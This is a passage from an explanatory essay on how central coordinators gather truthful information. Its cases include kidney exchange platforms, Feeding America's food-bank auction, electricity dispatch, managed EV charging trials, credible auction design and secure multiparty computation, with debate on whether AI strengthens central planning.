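An easy-to-match pair adds two transplants because it can swap with a hard-to-match pair that would otherwise go unmatched. Another hard-to-match pair adds none, because the platform already has more of them than it can match.

Suppose a hospital has two easy-to-match patient-donor pairs that could swap with each other. If it arranges the swap itself, its patients get two transplants. If it submits both pairs to a platform, each has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants. A hospital that cares about its own patients will therefore keep the pairs. But the platform could have used them to produce four transplants in the simple model, or just under three by a more realistic estimate.

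In 2014 Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth analysed what happens when hospitals match as many of their own patients as they can and send the platform only the rest. The hospitals truthfully describe the pairs they submit, but they withhold the ones the platform needs most.

Records of US exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 fit this account. Agarwal and colleagues found that 62% of the transplants took place within a single hospital, without any of the three main national platforms. In these in-house exchanges, 23% of type O donors gave to patients who did not need a type O kidney. The figure was 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform, and about half of those cases involved patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Hardly any of the in-house cases involved such patients. The researchers estimate that fixing the system would add 240 to 500 transplants a year.

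The hospitals' reasoning about easy pairs cannot explain all of this loss. A hospital that wanted only to help its own patients would still submit the pairs it could not match, and small hospitals would gain the most from doing so. But only about 30% of hospitals performing around 50 kidney transplants a year used the registry, compared with about 80% of those performing around 250.

Costs probably deter many of the small hospitals. The registry charged roughly $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and staff time. These costs are tiny compared with the value of a transplant to society, estimated at $1.1 million in one study, but most of that value goes to patients and insurers. The hospital receives $100,000 to $160,000 and has to pay for the operation.

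Ashlagi and Roth proposed a guarantee that the platform would consider only plans that match all the patients a hospital could have matched by itself, so the hospital with two easy pairs could submit them without risk. Agarwal and colleagues object that the guarantee works for a single round with a fixed set of patients. In practice, patients and donors arrive over time, and the guarantee may then reward hospitals for the wrong submissions.

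A proposed alternative is a points system, in which a hospital would earn points for the number of extra transplants each submission makes possible, with a small adjustment. In the simple model, submitting the two easy pairs would earn the hospital four transplants, compared with the two it could perform in-house. The platform can reward hospitals with transplants because it always has many hard-to-match patients and can choose which of them to match next without reducing the total.

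One drawback of points is that a patient's chance of getting a kidney would depend partly on their hospital's other patients. Points would also not cover a hospital's fees and staff time, so the researchers also recommend changing how insurers reimburse hospitals. The alternative is to require hospitals to use a national platform, which under certain assumptions would recover most of the lost transplants. Hospitals could still choose between platforms, since the country has enough patients for two or three to work efficiently.

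Reform had not gone nearly so far by the time of the study. When a hospital submitted an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without needing one for a friend or relative, most platforms rewarded the hospital by finding a kidney for one of its patients who had no donor. The National Kidney Registry had also begun to experiment with rewards for easy pairs, but apparently did not base them on the number of extra transplants. The estimated losses come from data that end in 2014, so today's losses may be larger or smaller.

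### Food banks

Feeding America collects surplus food from manufacturers and shops and distributes it by the truckload to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue, offering each load first to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the poverty in its area. That food bank had four to six hours to accept or refuse. A refusal counted against it as if it had accepted, because Feeding America needed to clear donors' warehouses quickly.

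Prendergast (2017) confirms in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that the queue gave each area food in proportion to its needs. But food banks got about three quarters of their food from other sources, and Feeding America knew little about what they already had. It once offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that had a warehouse full of them.

Asking food banks what they wanted would not have helped. Prendergast (2016) points out in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that if requests are free, "all hands are raised", much as all three households on the street claimed £20 for a charge. Selling the food would have made requests informative, but the food banks in the poorest areas might have had the least money.

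Prendergast, an economist, served on the committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and academics that designed a replacement, the Choice System. Food banks now bid for loads with an internal currency called shares, which they cannot exchange for money.

- **Budgets.** Each food bank starts with shares in proportion to the need in its area.
- **Bidding.** Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday. The highest bidder for a load wins it and pays what it bid.
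- **Recycling.** At midnight Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. If food banks spend 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total need gets 200.
- **Unwanted food.** Bids can go as low as minus 2,000, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.

The auction still runs twice a day. In November 2025, a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but was outbid on one of baby formula, which went for 40,000 shares, according to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025).

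Winners in the Choice System pay their own bids, so it is not a truthful mechanism. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, but other committee members preferred the clarity of paying what you bid. The bids are still far more informative than free requests. A food bank that exaggerates its need for potatoes has fewer shares left for cereal tomorrow, and the prices of past loads help it decide how much to bid. This works because food banks take part for years and more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. Someone who needed a single item once would have no reason to save shares.

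Several directors feared that an auction would favour large food banks. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," one committee member, John Arnold, told Prendergast. The committee therefore added protections for small food banks. Sealed bids prevented a large food bank from paying someone to watch the auction and outbid others at the last moment. Food banks that could not use a whole truckload could bid jointly and share it, and smaller ones could borrow shares without interest to buy expensive loads. They could also let a Feeding America employee bid for them or appeal to a fairness committee for more shares.

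Small food banks often used the credit, and about 11% of winning bids relied on it from 2008 to 2011. A few often bid jointly. They handed over their bidding only to cover a director's holiday, and by 2017 nobody had appealed to the fairness committee. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

The bids showed that food banks valued a pound of cereal as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because they already had plenty of produce. The old system had treated all pounds of food as equal. Food banks with generous local donors could now save their shares for scarce items, which left more of the cheaper food for the rest.

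Prendergast (2022), the published version of the study, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year by choosing closer loads. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. Supply grew sharply in the first few months, which suggests that the new system helped, but the study had no similar charity without an auction for comparison.

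Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old queue. Compared with this queue, the Choice System was worth as much to food banks as 32.7% more food, and about 88% of them were better off. Offering many loads at once accounted for 48% of the gain, while letting food banks show how much they wanted each load accounted for only 36%. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as willing to take whatever Feeding America offered, because they did not know when the next offer would come. A charity might therefore achieve a good part of the gain just by giving its members a full list of the day's food.

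Feeding America still cannot tell which food banks have generous local donors. The committee decided that a food bank selling surplus food to others for shares probably has more than enough, so Feeding America takes 10% of the proceeds. The tax discourages food banks from passing on food that others could use. According to Altmann, the food banks that depend most on the auction almost never sell, partly because of the tax and partly because of transport costs. The auction also cannot increase the supply of baby formula. The Missouri food bank lost to one in New York that bid more shares than Missouri had in its whole account.

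### Electricity dispatch

Many US power grids rely on a central optimiser every day. Power plants tell the grid operator how much electricity they can produce and at what price. The operator's software finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the power lines, and the operator tells each plant how much to produce.

Suppose the grid needs 150 megawatts for an hour, and three plants can supply 100 megawatts each. Their costs per megawatt-hour are $20, $30 and $32. The cheapest plan uses all of the $20 plant and half of the $30 plant. If the power lines have room to spare, the operator pays both plants $30 per megawatt-hour, the highest offer it needs to accept.

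At this price, no plant gains by departing from its instructions. The $20 plant earns $10 on every megawatt-hour, so it profits most by running at full power. The $30 plant has nothing to gain by producing more or less, and the $32 plant would lose money by running. The $20 plant also gains nothing by exaggerating its costs. If it reported a cost of $31, it would sell only half as much, and its profit would fall from $1,000 to $550.

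The $30 plant, however, can claim a cost of $31.99 and still sell 50 megawatts, which earns it almost $100. Competition from the $32 plant keeps that gain small. But if the $32 plant breaks down, the grid needs both of the others, and the $30 plant could ask for hundreds of dollars because it has market power, which a better optimiser would not remove.

Grid operators therefore need metering and enforcement as well as software. Meters record what each plant delivers, so a plant cannot collect payment for electricity it did not produce, and operators can penalise plants that depart from their instructions. Few coordinators can check compliance so easily. Grid operators can also estimate a plant's costs from its fuel and efficiency. When a seller faces too little competition, they can replace the seller's offer with one based on those costs.

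PJM, a grid operator that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, has an independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, that watches for abuse. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) must assess whether prices are competitive and whether the limits on bids work. The company also checks compliance, looks for manipulation and recommends changes to faulty rules. One of its tests is whether the grid could meet demand without a particular seller and that seller's two largest competitors. According to GridBeyond, an energy technology company, the monitor wants PJM to hold every seller that fails this test to an offer based on costs.

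*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) compared areas that adopted bid-based dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012. The change reduced the cost of generating electricity by 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with one another, their gains from this trade rose by 55%, and the cost of running uneconomical plants fell by 16%. These results are evidence for central coordination, since a single optimiser found trades that the older arrangements, such as power pools and deals between pairs of companies, had missed.

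Policing remains difficult. The monitor found PJM's energy market competitive in 2025 but not its capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available in future years (MyChesCo, *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*).

A dispatch system can also do harm when all the offers are honest, because the software counts only the costs that plants report. Asgari, Malloy and Liu estimate in *Market Dispatch and Emissions in U.S. Electricity Markets* that the same reforms increased environmental damage by $2 billion to $11 billion a year. More trade led to more electricity from cheap coal, which released more sulphur dioxide. The software did not count the harm to people who lived downwind, because they submitted no bids.

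In all these systems, the adopted or proposed solution keeps a central coordinator but changes its rules. The coordinator relies on what it can observe, such as a timetable, poverty figures or a meter reading. It depends on participants for the rest, and gets better information when they gain by reporting or are penalised for false reports.

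## Can a coordinator infer what people want instead of asking?

Coordinators had to work hard to get information from airlines and food banks. A coordinator with enough data might avoid that work by predicting what people want. On the street where three households compete for two charges, it could use past charging, commutes and battery levels to work out that A needs the power most. The households couldn't exaggerate how much they value a charge, because they wouldn't have to report it.

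### How AI could strengthen the centre

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is removing two obstacles to central control. Hayek thought that people could not pass on much of their useful knowledge, and that even if they could, no head office could process it all. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's systems in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now find such patterns in till records.

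In their model, a head office works with two café managers, and either the head office or the managers own the premises and ovens. Managers who own their café have an extra reason to put effort into it, because they could still profit from that effort if they fell out with the head office. But a head office that owns both cafés can run them as one business.

Let *V* be what a little more effort by a manager adds when everyone works together, and *v* what it adds when only that manager and head office work together, with one café. Running the cafés jointly multiplies *v* by λ. A manager working alone would achieve a share α of *v*. The manager's return on extra effort is then

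- V/3 + λv/6 if head office owns the cafés, and
- V/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them.

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing joint gains according to what each party contributes. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. It also strengthens head office's own incentive, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. For example, if a manager alone could achieve a fifth of *v*, λ has to exceed 1.6.

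Suppose each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. When head office works with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, so λ disappears from the first line and the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek concluded. If AI can record that knowledge, head office can own it too, and λ returns to the first line.

Processing capacity matters in a similar way. If there are *N* similar cafés and head office can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

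λ > (N/K) · [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With ten cafés and α still at one fifth, λ must exceed 2.49 if head office can follow five of the cafés, but only 1.24 if it can follow all ten.

Retailing offers some support. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig link such trends to information technology, though large retailers had other advantages too.

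Walmart is also in an easier position than most coordinators. It can give its staff orders, and its data come from purchases. Few people would buy ice cream they didn't want just to mislead a supermarket. Records are less reliable when people can easily change them and would gain by doing so.

### What the records leave out

From a year of charging data, a coordinator may be able to infer what a household needs on an ordinary Tuesday, but not that someone has just agreed to drive to a hospital 80 miles away tomorrow morning. The coordinator could collect more data, such as calendars and phone messages, but many households would refuse to share them.

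Records also show what people chose from the options they had, which may differ from what they wanted. Under Feeding America's old queue, food banks feared a long wait for the next offer, so they had reason to accept food they didn't want. Software trained on what they accepted would have overestimated how much they wanted potatoes.

Sometimes people learn what they want only by choosing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that people reveal much of what they want only through what they do in a market, so a planner cannot collect this knowledge beforehand. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. People can also learn what they want by choosing outside a market. When San Francisco officials worked on the school timetable, they discovered which conditions mattered to them by comparing schedules.

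Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept some of these limits. They note that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, and that it predicts what customers want less accurately when tastes are idiosyncratic. They expect AI to get better at both. That is plausible for rare cases, since AI has kept improving, but less plausible for preferences people have not yet formed.

### When central matching beats search

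How much a coordinator can learn by asking a few questions depends on the kind of preference. Shi's *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-sided Marketplaces* compares platforms that match customers with providers, such as TaskRabbit, with platforms that let people search. Airbnb gives customers a directory, while Upwork lets both sides search and make contact. Shi judges each approach by how much communication it takes to reach a good match.

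Central matching works well when preferences are easy to describe, meaning that answers to a standard questionnaire predict them accurately enough. Most people who order a taxi want one that is close, so the platform can choose it for them. Central matching becomes less attractive when preferences are idiosyncratic. A traveller who wants a flat for a week may care about the stairs, the light and the look of the kitchen, and can look through photographs faster than they can describe all this to a platform.

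Shi's paper appeared in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Language models probably make more preferences easy to describe, because people can explain in their own words what a questionnaire leaves out. Krier cites research in which written principles derived from a handful of stated preferences accurately reproduced people's values. If so, central matching would work in more settings.

But language models also make searching easier. An assistant can read 500 listings and show its user the best five, so the advantage of central matching may not grow. A traveller who recognises the right flat only on seeing it also still needs to see some flats. And Shi's measure doesn't account for honesty, since a model may perfectly understand a long description that is exaggerated.

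### When behaviour becomes a report

People who know how a coordinator uses their behaviour can mislead it even if it never asks them anything, as when a Spotify listener withholds a "like". Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect. If good performance permanently raises the target, people may hold back to keep the target low.

Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year, but the planners know only that it can make 100, so they set the first year's target at 100. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and another 100 roubles for each machine above it. Making each machine beyond the hundredth takes effort that the manager values at 40 roubles. The planners set the second year's target equal to the first year's output.

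| The manager's plan | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total gain | Machines made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 120 in both years | 1,000 + 2,000 − 800 = 2,200 | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | 2,400 | 240 |
| Make 100, then 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 + 2,000 − 800 = 2,200 | 3,200 | 220 |

The manager does better by hiding the factory's capacity in the first year, so the planners get 20 fewer machines. If a third year followed under the same rule, the manager would hold back in the second year too.

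Promising to leave the target at 100 would solve this only if the manager believed the planners. The manager would then make 120 machines in both years and gain 4,400 roubles. But after seeing the first year's output, the planners could save 2,000 roubles in bonuses by breaking the promise. A manager who expects them to do this will still hold back output.

Soviet managers behaved in much this way. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants and drew on the Soviet press for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Managers hid some capacity as a safety margin and avoided exceeding their targets by much, because planners would then raise the targets. The emigrants may have been unusually critical of the system, and interviews cannot measure how much output it lost.

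A later Soviet bonus scheme, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976, paid a factory more for volunteering a high target than for exceeding a low one. Within a single year, this rewards the manager for proposing a realistic target. But if planners use that year's results to set the next year's terms, the manager again has a reason to hold back.

The same thing could happen on the street if the coordinator gave evening charging slots to households that usually charge in the evening and asked the others to wait. A household that could wait until midnight would learn to plug in at seven so that the coordinator wouldn't see it as flexible. Better prediction would make this worse, because the coordinator would learn more about the household from each late charge.

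A coordinator can weaken the ratchet by basing each participant's target on what similar participants do. A factory can then produce more without raising its own target. This works poorly if the factories differ in ways the planners cannot see, or if they all agree to hold back.

### Letting a computer charge the car

Trials of managed charging for electric cars show how well a coordinator can do with modest information. Drivers typically tell an app how much charge they need and by when. Their cars supply data on charging, and software chooses when to charge them.

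Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, compared this with a simple price signal in Alberta, Canada. They recruited the owners of 202 electric cars and divided the cars at random into three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during off-peak hours. Owners in the second earned the same rate for all home charging but let software adjust when their cars charged. The third group carried on as before.

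The researchers wanted to know whether the cars would overload transformers, the equipment that links a small group of homes to the grid. Electric cars were still too scattered for a direct test, so the researchers treated sets of ten cars as if each set shared a transformer.

The price signal reduced overloads at peak times by about 70% but raised them by 133% at other times, because many cars started charging once the cheap hours began. Central control cut peak overloads by 66% and did not significantly change overloads at other times. On average, the highest demand on a transformer was 33% lower under central control than under the price signal.

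This is good evidence for a central coordinator. Drivers could tell from the price when electricity was cheap, but not when their neighbours would plug in. Separate hourly prices for each transformer could in principle provide that information, but Bailey and colleagues expect customers and regulators to resist them.

Drivers overrode the software in only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions (0.8%), though doing so meant losing that day's reward. However, 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left, compared with 9 of 70 in the price group. Nine of the 20 left after a software fault forced owners to reset their passwords. Excluding such cases, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

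*Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues, 2026) reports more overrides in a trial with 58 drivers in Washington state. Drivers overrode an average of 2.3 charging sessions a month. They earned $10 a month for keeping to three or fewer, which probably held the number down. EnergyHub, whose software the trial tested, commissioned the report from consultants at the Brattle Group.

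The participants in both trials had volunteered. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) instead started with nearly all of one Californian electricity supplier's customer households that were known to own an electric car and had no solar panels. They randomly assigned 12,174 households to different offers. Of those invited to the managed charging programme, 1.0% joined when there was no monthly payment and 4.6% joined when the payment was $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill.

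People who enrolled committed to very little, since they could refuse managed charging each time they plugged in. About 20% of them never used it, and they still received any monthly payment they had been promised.

Privacy may explain some of the reluctance, but people also seem to have wanted control. Roughly twice as many households accepted an offer that only monitored their charging as accepted unpaid managed charging. But only about 2% accepted the monitoring, so many households may have ignored the email.

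In a much larger trial, *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that an AI-managed charging tariff cut household demand at peak hours by 42%, with few overrides. However, Burlig and colleagues report that enrolment in that trial was also low. Low override rates therefore describe only the minority who agree to take part, and can't show that most drivers would accept central control.

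Whether enrolling a minority of owners is enough to prevent overloads depends on how many electric cars there are. Burlig and colleagues simulated local power lines in the same county, assuming that the software worked perfectly and no owners overrode it. If another 5% of households installed fast home chargers, enrolling 4.6% of them would prevent overloads on 56% of the lines. If another 25% installed them, enrolling the same share would prevent overloads on only 9% of the lines. The researchers suggest that regulators could require owners to register their chargers and then enrol them automatically.

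The trials also provide little evidence about honesty, because drivers had little to gain by lying. In Alberta, the reward did not depend on the departure time a driver entered, so someone leaving at nine could enter six to be safe and lose nothing. Entering an earlier time matters little when a typical charge takes about four hours and the car is at home all night. On a crowded grid, an early departure time could decide whose car charges first, so drivers would have the same reason to exaggerate as the households on the street.

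### Does AI favour the centre or the edges?

Krier's conclusion about where AI will lead is almost the opposite of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's. In Krier's view, governments took over many decisions because it was too expensive for large numbers of people to find one another, negotiate and enforce agreements. AI agents that bargain for individuals could remove most of that expense. For example, the parents of a child with asthma could have an agent charge diesel lorries for using their street, without any planner needing to know about the asthma. A lorry's agent could then pay or choose another route.

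The state would remain as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic risks that nobody should be allowed to pay to create. Krier concedes that someone must first decide whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to the road, and that this choice affects who ends up richer. The essay proposes such a system but reports no trial of it.

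In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb challenges their assumption about which knowledge AI will move. Headquarters holds much of a café chain's unwritten expertise, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many local decisions. If AI gives café owners headquarters' expertise, they may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but argue that the centre keeps its advantage where decisions depend strongly on one another.

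Both sides expect AI to turn unspoken preferences into machine-readable profiles, but they differ over who will hold them. Krier wants individuals to have complete control over the profiles their agents build. But a company or government can copy any profile that an agent can use, and in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is the better arrangement once local knowledge can be transferred and the gains from coordination are large enough. Who ends up holding the profiles depends on technical progress, but also on whether people are willing to hand them over and whether the law lets them refuse.

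## When the coordinator itself is not trusted

People asked to hand over information have to judge what the coordinator will do with it. Even a truthful mechanism makes honesty safe only if the coordinator applies the stated rule. Participants may suspect that it will change the rule after seeing their reports, or later use their data against them. Others may trust the coordinator completely but still not understand why honesty is safe.

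### The invented bid

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the simplest case of VCG, so bidders do best to bid honestly if the auctioneer follows the rule. If the two bids are £100 and £60, an auctioneer who sees both and keeps the money can claim that the second bid was £99. The winner then overpays by £39 and cannot tell, since a rival might really have bid £99. The loser, who learns only that someone else won, cannot tell either.

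Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a coordinator's departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if the coordinator does at least as well by following the rules as by departing from them safely. The definition assumes that the coordinator communicates with each participant privately. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The auctioneer's good reputation did not protect the customer, because cheating harms a reputation only if people discover it.

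The coordinator of the street's chargers would face the same temptation if it kept the fees. It could pretend that C had claimed £5.99 and charge A and B that amount each instead of £4.

Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested how people behave when cheating is possible. In each round, a seller saw bids from two buyers. The stated rule was to charge the winner the lower bid, but the seller could charge anything up to the winner's own bid. Of the 48 sellers, 45 overcharged at least once in ten rounds. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids.

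Buyers seem to have expected this. They bid about 83% of what the item was worth to them, compared with 101% when the seller had no control over the price. The item went to the buyer who valued it most about as often in both cases, so the harm was mainly financial and fell on the buyers. But a plan can turn out worse if some participants are more suspicious than others. If B distrusted the street's coordinator and claimed £3 instead of £6, the charge would go to C, who values it less.

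The sellers also showed some restraint, as only six always took the maximum even though they were anonymous and met new buyers each round, so they had no reputation to protect. When the instructions described only what sellers could do and left out the second-price rule, sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap. A stated rule therefore restrains sellers somewhat even when nobody can enforce it, but not enough to make honest bidding safe.

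### Which auctions remove the temptation

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so they would notice if the auctioneer overcharged them. But this gives bidders a reason to understate their values, as the households on the street would.

In an ascending auction, bidders still do best by being honest, and the auctioneer can't profit by cheating. The price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. Suppose the auctioneer has no use for the item and thinks each of two bidders is equally likely to value it at any amount from £0 to £100. One quits at £60. The auctioneer can now sell for £60, or pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price climb to £70. The remaining bidder's value is somewhere between £60 and £100, so the chance that they will pay £70 is three in four. The lie would bring in £52.50 on average, less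 than the £60 on offer. In the sealed auction, the auctioneer could cheat without risk because the winner had already revealed that they would pay £100.

The auctioneer would still gain by cheating when the price is low. If the rival quits at £30, pushing the price to £50 brings in £35.71 on average, compared with £30 from an honest sale. The auctioneer can remove this temptation by announcing a minimum price of £50 at the start, which is also the minimum that earns the most revenue in this example.

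Akbarpour and Li prove that a seller has to give up one of three desirable properties:

| Auction | Bidders each send one sealed bid | Honesty is best for bidders | Following the rules is best for the auctioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result covers auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and in which only winners pay. It assumes that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Which property to give up depends on the setting. For example, some online advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for an ascending price.

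Researchers have since found further ways to cheat. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the first-price auction that would earn the most stops being credible if the seller has private information about its own costs, while an ascending auction can still be credible. Banchio and colleagues also point out that public announcements do not rule out secret deals, because bidders may be unable to verify that the seller did not approach one of them beforehand.

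Auctions can use encryption to avoid the trilemma. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an earlier design, the deferred revelation auction, in which bidders first lock in their bids and then reveal them. An auctioneer who wants to invent a bid of £99 has to do so before seeing the real bids, and risks winning the item. The design is truthful, credible and takes only two rounds if nobody can break the encryption and bidders' values meet a technical condition.

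### Computing with numbers that nobody sees

Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers could reassure bidders by publishing the two highest bids. But bidders may want to keep those bids private.

*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that privacy and honest pricing can conflict even if nothing is published. Suppose three bidders value an item at 100, 10 and 1, so the winner should pay 10. To avoid learning more than necessary about the lowest bidder, the auctioneer can start at 100 and work downwards, asking whether each bidder would pay at least that much and stopping at 10. But the auctioneer then knows that the winner will pay 100 before learning the correct price, and can charge 100. If the price rises from the bottom instead, cheating is no longer profitable, but the auctioneer learns that the third bidder gave up after 1.

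In an auction with at least three bidders and three possible values, no fixed procedure for questioning bidders privately can both hide how far the lower bids fall below the price and remove the seller's incentive to cheat. The proof assumes that a single auctioneer receives all the answers. Secure multiparty computation instead divides the auctioneer's work among several computers, none of which has access to the bids.

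Suppose the three households on the street want to know the total value they place on charging without revealing their individual values, which are £10 for A, £6 for B and £4 for C.

1. Each household splits its value into three pieces between 0 and 99. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its value, ignoring any hundreds.
2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other households.
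3. Each household adds the three pieces it now holds and announces the last two digits.
4. The last two digits of the sum of these announcements are the total.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 37 | 81 | 92 | 10 |
| B's value | 55 | 18 | 33 | 6 |
| C's value | 72 | 45 | 87 | 4 |
| Announced | 64 | 44 | 12 | 20 |

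B receives the number 81 from A, but would have been just as likely to receive it if A's value had been £3 or £50. B can work out from the total that A and C together value charging at £14, but not how much of that is A's. If B and C share their values with each other, however, they can subtract them from the total to find A's, and no method that announces the total can prevent this.

The procedure also relies on everyone to add correctly, and it doesn't stop C from entering £7 instead of £4. A coordinator that keeps people's reports private still needs a rule that gives them a reason to report honestly.

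### Sugar beet and flight slots

An auction has to compare numbers as well as add them, which takes more messages between the computers. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes what was, to their knowledge, the first large-scale practical use of the technique. Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contracts with Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its support for beet, contracts needed to move to the farmers who could use them most profitably.

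The solution was a national auction in which farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. These bids would have revealed a farmer's productivity and financial position, which Danisco could have used when renegotiating contracts. But Danisco would not let the growers' association run the auction alone, partly because some contracts secured farmers' debts to the company. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive.

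Danisco, the association and a research project therefore each ran one of three servers. Farmers' computers split and encrypted the bids so that no server could learn anything from its own share, although any two servers could have combined their shares to reconstruct all the bids. The servers searched for the price at which supply matched demand by repeatedly testing the middle of the price range and discarding half of it, which took about 12 secure comparisons. They then revealed that price and how much each farmer would trade at it.

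Three ordinary laptops ran the computation on 14 January 2008. It covered 1,229 bidders and about 2,400 bids, according to CBS's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). The bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. The researchers did not time the real auction, but in tests with random bids on the same laptops, the computation took at most 15 minutes for 500 farmers and less than an hour and a half for 3,000.

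Farmers still had to trust that no two of the three organisations would pool their data, and that all three would follow the procedure. The system did not check whether bidders had tampered with the bidding software, because the researchers considered the risk too small to justify a check. In a survey after bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that confidentiality was important. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that most farmers would have had no idea how the technique worked. Those farmers could still judge whether Danisco and the growers' association were likely to conspire.

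SlotMachine, a European research project that ran until the end of 2022, applied the technique to flight delays. Airlines keep the cost of delaying each flight secret, which has hampered slot swaps between them. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary on the European Union's research database, an optimiser proposes orders for the flights, and a separate "privacy engine" uses secure multiparty computation to evaluate them against the airlines' private preferences. The optimiser then improves on the most promising orders. Airlines earn credits by accepting extra delay and spend them to move other flights forward, much as food banks earn and spend shares.

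The project built a working prototype, but the summary gives no running times or flight counts. Speed matters more here than in the beet auction because the optimiser may have to use the privacy engine to evaluate many possible flight orders before a storm arrives.

Different parties, including airlines, can host the computers that do the private calculations. Airlines have to trust that these hosts will not combine the data they hold. The evaluations could also reveal private information. If the optimiser received exact scores, it could swap two of an airline's flights, compare the scores before and after, and learn something about what delays cost that airline.

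### When honesty is safe but looks risky

Some people misreport even when the coordinator is trustworthy and honesty cannot hurt them. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. Applicants rank the places they want, and software matches them with programmes by a method called deferred acceptance, which starts by putting each applicant forward for their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers and rejects the rest, who go forward for their next choice. A programme can later drop someone it has kept if a stronger applicant arrives. A rejection therefore does not harm an applicant's chances elsewhere, so applicants lose nothing by aiming high.

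Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the programmes never saw the applicants' lists. Almost everyone should have preferred the funded place. But of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 137 (19.5%) ranked it above the funded place or left the funded place out.

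The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter, and on the website, that false rankings could only hurt them. In a telephone survey, the most common reasons applicants gave for misreporting were that they thought their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve them. Only three blamed misunderstanding or distrust of the system, but people who misunderstand a rule may not realise it. Applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely as others to misreport.

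The researchers estimate that only 3 to 10 applicants lost a scholarship because of these mistakes, as most of the others would not have won one anyway. But the study could detect only the most obvious mistakes. A coordinator that learns from past reports could also be misled by these lists, because taken literally they mean that many students prefer to go without a scholarship.

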